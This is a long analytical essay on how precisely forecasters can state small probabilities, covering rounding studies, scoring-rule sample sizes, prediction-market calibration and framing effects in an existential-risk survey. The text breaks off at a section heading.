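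Some of the same researchers had run a simpler test in 2015, rounding forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33. Rounding to 0.10 made superforecasters' forecasts significantly less accurate. Other forecasters lost significant accuracy only at 0.33, which leaves four possible answers. The researchers reported no significant loss at 0.05 for any group.

Kokotajlo (2019) reported a stronger version of the result in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writing that rounding to the nearest 0.05 had lowered superforecasters' accuracy and concluding that they really were using all 101 whole percentages. According to a correction now attached to the claim, the right figure may be 0.10. This affects Alexander's defence of the extra digit, because the 2015 test supports the use of numbers between 30% and 40% but does not show that 37% is any better than 35%.

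It also doesn't show that the 7 in 37% carries no information. About three quarters of the forecasts in the 2018 data were already multiples of five, and rounding to the nearest five moves the rest by only one or two points. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, moving a forecast worsens the expected score by the square of the distance moved. Averaged over all the forecasts, that comes to about 0.000065, less than a tenth of 1% of the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093. Even if none of their forecasts had been multiples of five, the loss would have been under 0.3%. An effect that small could easily go undetected in a few hundred questions, because each involves a good deal of luck.

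It is also more plausible that every estimate contains some error, which shrinks as the forecaster improves, than that forecasters have a fixed number of mental slots and gain a few more with practice. Someone torn between 10% and 15%, but leaning towards 10%, might say 12%. Rounding to 10% discards the hesitation, which may have been slightly informative. On this view, further digits gradually become less informative, and "eleven bins" roughly measures the size of the errors rather than marking a point beyond which further digits are worthless.

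### Overconfidence in the lowest bin

Rounding forecasts below 14% hurt superforecasters' accuracy much more than that of forecasters as a whole. Rounding everything in that range to 7.1% worsened the superforecasters' score by 85.8% on average and by 32.2% on the median question. For all forecasters together, the score worsened by only 3.4% on average and improved by 0.5% on the median question. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, rounding improved the whole group's score by 1.1% on average and by 7.5% on the median question.

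Overconfidence explains how making forecasts vaguer can improve them. If forecasters say 2% about events that happen 10% of the time, rounding 2% to 7.1%, the midpoint of its bin, moves the forecast closer to the truth. The expected Brier score falls from 0.0964 to 0.0908, which is about 6% better. The expected logarithmic score goes from −0.41 to −0.33, which is about 19% better. Rounding helps in this example whenever events that forecasters call 2% happen more than about 4.6% of the time, which is halfway between 2% and 7.1%.

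The crowd's small probabilities could still have contained information despite this result. Suppose events called 1% happen 8% of the time and events called 5% happen 12%. The forecaster has ranked the two groups correctly and got the gap between them right, but both numbers are seven points too low. Rounding both to 7.1% would still improve the score. The test combines two abilities, telling small risks apart and putting them at the right level, so failure at the second can hide success at the first.

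Someone who gives a very low estimate of an existential risk may be right that it is smaller than another risk but wrong to put it at one in ten thousand. Superforecasters were good enough at both ranking events and assigning them probabilities that rounding their forecasts made them less accurate, so their forecasts below 14% deserve more credit than other people's.

(Forecasting systems built on language models have shown the opposite habit, avoiding numbers below 5% even when the evidence supported them. This need not spoil their calibration, but it leaves few small numbers to test.)

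### Precision in log-odds

Equal bins work poorly for small probabilities. If someone can use eleven of them, the lowest runs from 0 to about 9% and groups 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.08 together. The blogger niplav (2023) makes the same complaint about high probabilities in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*. Bins of five percentage points treat 96% and 99.99999% as about as similar as 51% and 55%, although the first two are very different claims.

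niplav's remedy is to measure precision in log-odds, and to blur the forecasts with random noise instead of rounding them. The method works as follows:

1. Convert each probability to log-odds.
2. Add a random amount between −w/2 and +w/2, where w is the width of the noise.
3. Convert the result back to a probability and compute the logarithmic score.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores.
5. Widen the noise until the average score has dropped by 0.01. The width at that point is the precision of the forecasts, and a smaller width means finer forecasts.

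The result was 1.19 for the public forecasts on Metaculus, 1.28 for the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets, 1.32 for the website PredictionBook, and 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys. The calculations use natural logarithms, so these figures are on the same scale as the log-odds used earlier for 0.01 and 0.0001. niplav calls the units bits, which would mean logarithms to base 2. In bits, the figures would range from about 1.7 to 2.2.

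Noise with a width of 1.2 in log-odds would turn a forecast of 50% into something between 35% and 65%, and a forecast of 1% into something between 0.55% and 1.8%. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are 4.6 units apart, nearly four times that width, but this gap alone is not enough to conclude that ordinary forecasters can easily tell them apart.

The method can't support that conclusion, because its answer does not depend on whether the forecasts were any good. Write x for the log-odds of a forecast and o for the outcome, 1 or 0. The logarithmic score of the forecast is then

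o·x − ln(1 + eˣ)

The noise is as likely to raise x as to lower it by the same amount, so on average it leaves o·x unchanged. All of the loss comes from the other term, which doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, if the forecast is 80% and the noise adds +1 or −1 to x with equal probability, the average score drops by 0.080 whether or not the event happens.

Reversing every outcome in the Metaculus records would therefore turn good forecasts into terrible ones but leave the width at 1.19. The width reflects how far the forecasts lie from 50%, because the same noise is penalised more heavily in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Probabilities picked at random between 0 and 100% would also give a width of about 1.2. The cut-off of 0.01 is another weakness, and niplav admits that it is probably arbitrary.

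There is still a case for measuring precision in log-odds. The result of rounding log-odds into bins and scoring again does depend on the outcomes, so it could show whether forecasters separate 1% from 3% as well as 25% from 50%. niplav tried this method and rejected it because the scores fluctuated in small data sets, though the underlying decline was already visible in a made-up set of 2,000 forecasts.

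### What the tournament left untested

The average forecast in the 2018 data came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues report that their findings were generally consistent at shorter and longer horizons. The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size changed considerably with the horizon in the 2015 draft. Across all horizons in that draft, rounding superforecasters' estimates into seven equal bins reduced their accuracy by 37.7% on average. Leaving out near-certain forecasts from a question's last two weeks reduced the loss to 22.3%. For forecasts made at least 83 days ahead, the average loss was 10.3% and the median was 5.6%. For the crowd as a whole, the loss at that horizon was no longer statistically significant. Fine distinctions improved accuracy less as the horizon lengthened, even within a single year, which is a bad sign for estimates about events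 decades away.

Probabilities below 1% are a separate problem because the data contain hardly any of them. According to Kokotajlo, the tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Many forecasts moved to the extremes as deadlines approached, and 19% of all forecasts in the 2018 data were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues report that forecasters typed in numbers and could be as precise as they liked, but the finest scale their article considers has 101 steps, one for each whole percentage.

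The scoring removed any detail there might have been in forecasts near zero. To avoid infinitely bad scores, the researchers changed every 0 to 0.01 before applying the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who thought an event had a one in ten thousand chance, and entered 0, therefore got the same score as one who thought it had a one in a hundred chance. The Brier score needed no such change, but it gives the two beliefs nearly the same score.

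The superforecasters' 85.8% is evidence that they can tell 1% from 10%, but it would have been much the same if they could not tell 0.01% from 1%. A finer answer scale alone would not have been enough to test that ability, because 380 questions would have produced too few events. If every event had a 1% chance, about four would have happened, and if every event had a 0.01% chance, probably none would have.

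## How many forecasts it takes to check a very small probability

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the probability of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the forecaster's 1% starts to look too high. The Good Judgment tournament's 380 questions would have been enough for this test. If the forecaster says 0.01% instead, about 30,000 events have to fail to happen to raise the same doubt, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is also about 5%. In general, the number of events needed is roughly three divided by the probability.

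Choosing between 1% and 0.01% is easier than testing 0.01% by itself. Each event that doesn't happen favours 0.01% by a factor of only 1.01, because the chance of it not happening was 99.99% if the probability was 0.01% and 99% if it was 1%. After 300 non-events, these factors multiply to about 20 in favour of 0.01%. An event that does happen favours 1% by a factor of 100, which cancels about 460 non-events.

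A tester could therefore accept 0.01% if nothing happens in 300 cases, and accept 1% if anything does. This rule would be wrong about 5% of the time if the true probability were 1%, and about 3% of the time if it were 0.01%. But passing the test wouldn't show that the probability is 0.01%, because events with a probability of 0.03% would pass 91% of the time, and events with a probability of one in a billion would almost always pass.

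Another test is to have the forecaster sort questions into a 1% pile and a 0.01% pile. If the forecaster is accurate and each pile has 500 questions, about five of the events in the 1% pile should happen, and probably none in the other. If the sorting were random, all five would land in the 1% pile only one time in 32. So about a thousand independent questions could give fairly good evidence that someone can tell the two probabilities apart.

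Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Seismologists have to compare forecasts of this size. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical region of 10,000 independent cells, each with the same chance of an earthquake, and compares a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large. The higher forecast implies earthquakes in about ten cells, and the lower one in about three. Under either the Brier or the logarithmic score, the data clearly favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than two do.

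If anywhere from two to 12 cells are active, we can't clearly tell which forecaster is better. If 0.001 is exactly right, more than 12 cells will be active only about 21% of the time. So even with 10,000 trials, a perfect forecaster will usually fail to clearly beat a rival who is wrong by a factor of three. The same comparison for a probability of 0.0001 would take 100,000 trials.

### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

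A thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the problem look far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

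Write e for G's floor, here 0.01. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Only a fraction e of the events have true probabilities below the floor, so G is wrong about one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, G's expected logarithmic score is worse than F's by an amount of order e, and G's expected Brier score by an amount of order e².
3. Averaged over all events, the differences are of order e² and e³.
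4. The score on a single forecast has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This must be much smaller than the difference between F and G.
5. N must therefore be of order 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score.

With a floor of 0.01, the check takes a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tiny risks.

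Their figures are orders of magnitude, and keeping the constants raises the one for the logarithmic score. The average difference is e²/4 for the logarithmic score and e³/3 for the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.039 respectively. Each forecaster would need to make about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

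Nearly all the variance in this design comes from ordinary events. F might forecast 50% on a hundred elections while G forecasts 90% on a hundred near-certainties, and their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the floor. If F and G answer the same questions, this variance cancels, because they give identical forecasts above 1% and so get identical scores on those questions. Only the questions below the floor contribute to the comparison.

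Take an event with a true probability p below the floor. If it doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score beats G's by ln[(1 − p)/(1 − e)], which is about e − p. If it happens, F's score is worse by ln(e/p). F's expected advantage is therefore about

(e − p) − p × ln(e/p)

Averaging over all values of p from 0 to e gives e/2 − e/4, or e/4. The variance of the advantage comes almost entirely from the few events that happen, so it is roughly the average of p × [ln(e/p)]², which is also e/4.

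F's expected advantage under the Brier score is (e − p)², which averages e²/3. F loses about 2(e − p) when an event happens, so the variance of the advantage is roughly the average of 4p(e − p)², which is e³/3.

For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average advantage must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The number of questions below the floor is then

n = 1.645² × variance / (mean advantage)²

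The test needs 10.8/e questions with the logarithmic score and 8.1/e with the Brier score. If it also includes questions above the floor, it needs a hundred times as many in total, because only one question in a hundred is informative.

| Design, with a floor of 1% | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | about 2 billion each | about 2 trillion each |
| The same questions for both | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
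| The same questions, all below the floor | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The Brier score's huge disadvantage disappears in the paired designs because the noise around its tiny differences between F and G is now tiny too.

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the total advantage follows a bell curve. The average probability below the floor is 0.5%, so 1,100 questions would produce only five or six events and 800 would produce about four. Serafini and colleagues warn against the bell-curve approximation for this kind of data and use exact binomial intervals instead. Under a Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare events, F has about a 93% chance of winning on the logarithmic score after 1,100 questions and would need closer to 1,400 to reach 95%.

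Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary events, and those disagreements would hide the effect of small differences near zero on their scores. Before learning the answers, the tester would have to pick out the questions on which one forecaster gave a probability below 1%, and score those separately.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that such overestimates are undetectable in principle. The example they worry about, a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, is even easier to detect. If the event doesn't happen in any of 300 such cases, that is enough to cast doubt on the forecasts. But the test has to use questions on which the forecaster makes this mistake, because someone could be accurate about 300 obscure elections and still exaggerate the danger from AI.

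### The penalties for guessing too low and too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' records are extremely sensitive to underestimates of rare events. On a single question this is certainly true of the logarithmic score. A forecaster who says 0.0001 instead of 0.01 loses about 460 times as much if the event happens as they gain if it doesn't. (The loss of 4.6 and the gain of 0.01 are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios of 100 and 1.01, so adding up the scores is another way of weighing the evidence.)

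The table shows how much worse a forecaster's expected score per question is than it would be if they stated the true probability.

| Stated | True | Logarithmic cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0362 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.00008 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0000008 |

Mistaking a 1% risk for a 0.01% risk adds almost four times as much to the expected penalty under the logarithmic score as the reverse mistake does. Under the Brier score, the two mistakes add the same amount. But if the true risk is 0.1%, a tenfold overestimate adds nearly five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, even under the logarithmic score.

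Compared with the correct probability, an overestimate scores slightly worse on every question where the event doesn't happen, while an underestimate scores worse only when it does. If the true probability is 0.001, there is about a 74% chance that 300 questions will pass without an event. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.0001 will have a better score than one who gave the correct number. A short record can therefore favor underestimates, though a single event would reverse the ranking.

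Serafini and colleagues point out that the Brier score, on average, ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 0.0021. The logarithmic score ranks a forecast of zero last because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability should choose the higher end of the range because the penalties are unequal. In a note, they give the more exact rule of reporting the average. Someone who thinks 0.01 and 0.0001 are equally likely to be right should report 0.00505, about half the larger number and about fifty times the smaller one.

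The Brier score leads to the same answer, so the unequal penalties aren't the cause. The average is simply the forecaster's probability of the event. If someone gives a 1% chance to the view that the risk is 1%, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, to their average. So nobody can sincerely report a risk below one in ten thousand without being more than 99% sure that the people who say 1% are wrong.

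### Why existential risks don't supply enough cases

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but rare events tend to come in groups. A war between nuclear powers would make dozens of improbable things happen at once, from oil embargoes to mass evacuations. Suppose 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, and the events in each group either all happen or all fail to happen. The test then has only 30 independent cases. If each group has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that none of them does, so a record with no events is very weak evidence about whether the 1% forecasts were accurate.

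The way related forecasts are weighted can change whether a prediction market seems to overestimate or underestimate small probabilities. On Polymarket, a large online exchange, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents is usually read as a probability of 8%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades there. When they gave every contract equal weight, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average, as if the market had overestimated the probability of unlikely events. When they instead grouped related contracts, such as those on the different candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1% on average.

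Both results are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the direction of the apparent bias depends on what counts as one case. Weighted by money spent, the loss was 19.3%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and measured how calibration varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trade. Trades on the same event are linked, so hundreds of millions of trades can contain far fewer independent cases. After allowing for these links, the paper attributed about half of the variation to estimation noise.

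Suitable questions are also scarce, and tournament organisers have had good reasons to avoid them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the Good Judgment tournaments needed questions on which forecasters could improve. Asking whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow would have been useless, because virtually everyone would have got it right. The article replies to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had accused the project of pretending to assess extreme risks, by saying that assessing such risks was never its aim. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that nobody has tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for these risks. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but they don't know how quickly.

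Software can now write questions in bulk, which could ease the shortage, but the outcomes would have to be recorded with very few errors. Suppose the people or programs that settle the questions wrongly record a "yes" once in every thousand questions. In a test of 30,000 events that each have a 0.01% chance, about three would happen and about 30 more would be wrongly recorded as having happened. The forecasts of someone who correctly gave each event a 0.01% chance would then look too low by a factor of eleven.

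A better scoring rule can't make up for missing cases. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) makes this point in general terms. Suppose one model of the world gives a small weight ε to a possibility that another model leaves out. If the number of observations multiplied by ε is small, an analyst can't tell the models apart from the data, whatever scoring rule they use. With 380 observations and a weight of 0.0001, the product is 0.038.

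There is only one humanity, so a yearly question about extinction supplies one case a year. The test that needs 300 cases would take 300 years, and the one that needs 30,000 would take far longer than recorded history. The yearly risk would also have to stay constant. Tetlock and colleagues report that critics use this problem to argue that there is no point in trying to improve such forecasts. The critics say it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated on extreme risks, and the answer would still come from a single run of history. They also say nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war.

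Extinction would count against a low estimate, but nobody would be left to record it, so the track record can contain only survivals. A forecaster who puts the annual probability at 0.0001 will therefore outscore one who puts it at 0.01 in every year that anyone survives to score, even if 0.01 is correct. Researchers can still score forecasts of smaller disasters or use indirect checks.

### Published calibration data below 2%

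The published data on small probabilities come mostly from questions about politics, sport, prices and the weather, and they are very coarse near zero. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), an early example, reported that users were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities. Its chart covered 48 questions, and the lowest bin ran from 1% to 5%. Even if all 48 questions had been about events with a 1% chance of happening, there would have been a 62% chance that none of the events happened.

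Markets have far more data, but Le excludes every trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents, because near 0 and 100 cents even the smallest price change shifts the log-odds a lot. The exclusion matters because the corrections get larger towards those extremes. For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month from closing, Le found that the log-odds implied by the price should be multiplied by about 1.83. Applying the same correction to a 1-cent contract would turn 1% into about 0.02%. That might be right, but Le excluded the trades that could confirm it.

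Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include the lowest prices and divide them into one-cent bins. Returns vary erratically at these prices because a small error in the probability is a large fraction of the price. Across all purchases below 10 cents, the average gap between price and outcome was between −0.23 and +0.24 percentage points, depending on the weighting. An error of that size would be tolerable for a 1% forecast, at about a quarter of the forecast probability, but it would be more than twenty times a 0.01% forecast.

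Prices for Kalshi's cheapest contracts were much less accurate. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. A third of the prices were between 1 and 10 cents, and people who bought at those prices lost over 60% of their money on average. Fees explain only a small part of that loss, so the events must have happened well under half as often as the prices implied. The tournament crowd had made the opposite mistake, giving unlikely events probabilities that were too low.

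Prices also measure belief less well near zero. Kalshi contracts trade only at whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on an event with a 0.01% chance can't trade for less than one on an event with a 1% chance. At the lowest price, someone who is sure that the event won't happen has to put up 99 cents to win one cent, and may have better uses for the money. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, but other explanations could fit the same prices.

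## How the answer scale and wording change small-probability estimates

Unlike prediction markets with a one-cent minimum price, surveys in principle let people answer 0.01%, or even 0.000001%, but whether they do depends heavily on how the question is worded and presented. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of the public attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between experts and superforecasters that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

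### One sample, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also asked 912 college graduates its questions about extinction. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalls wondering at first whether the tournament had taught anyone anything, since people recruited online gave much the same answers.

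The researchers then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
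|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimate for extinction fell by 13.6 units in log-odds, about three times the distance between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. Estimates for lesser catastrophes also fell sharply.

AI's share of the total risk hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. This ratio is a crude measure, and some respondents may have answered one question by adjusting their answer to the other. Still, estimates of how large one risk was relative to the other were fairly consistent across the two forms, even though estimates of each risk's size differed greatly.

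### The scale or the examples?

The second form differed from the first in two ways, because it changed the scale and also supplied rare events for comparison. The researchers therefore filled only two of the four cells that would be needed to separate the causes:

| | No rare examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | 5% | – |
| "1 in X" | – | 1 in 15 million |

A third difference was that everyone had already answered once. People who get the same question again, with a list of rare events attached, may take it as a hint that their first answer was too high.

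The scale alone could plausibly affect people's estimates. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and they see "1 in a million" in the context of lotteries. Writing 1 in 15 million as a percentage means writing 0.0000067%, which few people have ever needed to do.

One known effect of notation would have raised the answers on the "1 in X" form, though. Denes-Raj and colleagues found in three experiments that people judge an unlikely event less likely when its chance is given as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. If 1 in 20 also feels smaller than 5 in 100, someone expressing a fixed feeling of danger would have to give a higher probability on the "1 in X" form. Whatever lowered the survey answers outweighed this effect.

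In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers debated whether the examples or the answer scale explained the lower estimates, and one reader proposed a test. One group would see rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would see "1 in X" with mostly ordinary examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group would give lower answers if the examples were responsible, and the second would if the scale were.

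The institute has run a test similar to half of this one. It kept the "1 in X" form but cut the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest one left. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, they meant only that the risk was less likely than anything on the list, and their number came from the researchers who wrote it. The examples therefore explain some of the factor of 750,000, but the behaviour of several respondents isn't enough to show how much.

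### Anchors and overestimated deaths

Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. In a 1974 demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what share of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with Africa.

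Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in 1978, in a study much closer to the extinction survey. They asked Americans how many people died each year from 41 causes. For reference, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed about 1,000. The first group generally gave higher estimates for the other causes, even though both groups answered on the same scale. But the estimates differed by much less than the fiftyfold gap between the two reference figures, so anchoring of the usual strength does not obviously explain a drop by a factor of 750,000.

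Unlike a single anchor, a list of ten examples shows people what very small probabilities mean. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, many respondents meant little more than "unlikely" by their first answers, and the list gave them a way to say how unlikely.

The 1978 study is better known for finding that people overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as diabetes and stroke. This pattern doesn't show that the public's 5% for extinction is also an overestimate, because it predicts an overestimate only if extinction is in fact very unlikely, and the extinction survey was supposed to help find that out.

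### Risks that people ignore until someone asks

Asking people for a probability can also change their estimate. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post on the institute's research plans, Morris (2023) says that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone makes them think about it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring a thing disturbs it.

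Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, studied the two tendencies together. They start from earlier experiments in which people learned the odds by choosing repeatedly between two options. When the options were a sure gain of 3 and a 10% chance of gaining 32, people chose the gamble only 28% of the time, although it was worth 3.2 on average. When the same amounts were losses, they chose the gamble 60% of the time, although it lost more on average. In both cases people behaved as if the 10% event were rarer than it was. Yet people asked to estimate the probability of a rare event tend to overestimate it.

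A 10% chance is far larger than 1 in 15 million, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how people estimate extinction risk. They suggest that a person could live as though the risk were negligible and still sincerely write 5% on a form. It would then be unclear whether the person's degree of belief is the 5% or the negligible probability implied by their behavior.

### Splitting an event into scenarios

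Asking about an event's possible causes separately can also raise the total estimate. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings it to mind, and people don't lower their estimates for the other causes enough to compensate.

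Reluctance to write small numbers makes this worse. Someone might put the chance of extinction this century at 1%, then answer separate survey questions about AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pandemics and asteroids. If they never go below 0.5% because anything smaller feels like saying "impossible", their five answers will add up to at least 2.5%. With ten causes, the total would be at least 5%.

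Splitting an outcome into separate pathways does not always raise its estimated probability. When people are told the probability of each pathway, they sometimes judge the outcome less likely, perhaps because seeing several low numbers makes it seem far-fetched. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of this effect. The effect need not conflict with the finding that splitting raises estimates, since that finding comes from people who estimated the pathway probabilities themselves.

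Splitting an event into stages that must all occur also tends to lower the estimate. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Morris, points out that the tournament counted humanity as extinct if its population fell to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of eight billion people. Grilo guesses that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors, and expects that they would have given much lower numbers if they had been asked about each stage in turn. If so, the 5% is partly an estimate of a different, more likely event.

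### Whether experts would move as far

A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, told readers of its announcement that the organisers had thought a lot about framing when they designed the tournament, but not much about this kind, and that the size of the effect surprised them. (The plan by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, has a section on choosing tools for eliciting probabilities.) The staff member thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views that the form of the question was less likely to shape, and because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

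Both reasons are sensible, but estimates could be "less affected" than by a factor of 750,000 and still change a great deal. One reader supposed that the change of form would lower the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. The staff member would still be right, since both factors are smaller than 750,000. But the median estimates for extinction would be 1 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 170,000 for the experts, so the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

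An expert who has said 3% for years will probably say "1 in 33" if asked for odds, but this consistency may show only that the expert can convert percentages, not that they have a settled view of the risk. A more informative test would take experts who have never put a number on the risk and randomly assign them to give either a percentage or odds. In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds form on superforecasters or experts.

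### Which answer to believe

The way the question was asked partly determined the public's answers. Since the two medians for extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 866 (the square root of 750,000) or more, whatever the true probability is. But the gap doesn't show which one. Respondents had more information about rare events when they gave the lower estimates, but they also saw a list that may have lowered their answers.

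Both estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, 5% and 1 in 15 million, imply comparisons with known risks that someone could reasonably reject. If 5% is right, humanity is about five times as likely to die out by 2100 as an American is to die in a car accident over a lifetime. If 1 in 15 million is right, a person is about 50 times as likely to die by lightning, using the figure listed in the survey, as humanity is to die out by 2100.

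Averaging the two answers does not solve the problem. The plain average is 2.5%, half of the first answer, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 17,000. These results differ by a factor of more than 400, and the survey gives no basis for choosing between the methods.

The experts' 3% for AI also can't be dismissed because the public gave a similar figure and then abandoned it, since two groups can arrive at similar numbers in different ways. Karger concludes only that the result should give pause to anyone relying on the tournament's figures, and that people who put them into models should allow for more uncertainty.

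### Testing ways of asking

Researchers can find out which form of a question works better by testing it on questions with known answers. Karger tried this in the interview in Rodriguez and Harris, asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then gave the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so the example cut the error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. As Karger said, one success doesn't show that examples help on average.

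Morris describes two tests for skilled forecasters with good incentives. One checks whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict each other. The other uses simulated worlds that the researchers built, so they know the true probabilities. The post also raises the possibility of asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as lightning. Stan Pinsent, another commenter, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (for example, 1% to 10% or 0.1% to 1%) and then narrowing it down. People can do this without knowing how risky lightning is, and they have to choose between 1% and 0.01% before they give an exact figure.

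By September 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities for the Forecasting Research Institute. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though Karger did not know whether the difference would persist. A year later the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

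A way of asking that produces accurate estimates for bee stings might not do so for extinction, which has no base rate. Karger proposes moving towards extinction gradually, with questions such as how likely a random person will be to die by lightning fifty years from now. Past data are still relevant to that question but less reliable, since technology may change the risk. If a way of asking stayed accurate as the data became less relevant, there would be some reason to trust it where no data exist.

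## Disagreement over existential risks and whether short-term skill carries over

A forecaster who is accurate on ordinary questions might not be accurate about extinction. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats extending track records to distant events as an open problem. Most of the evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recorded how much skilled people disagree about these risks and has begun to produce scores.

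### How the tournament worked

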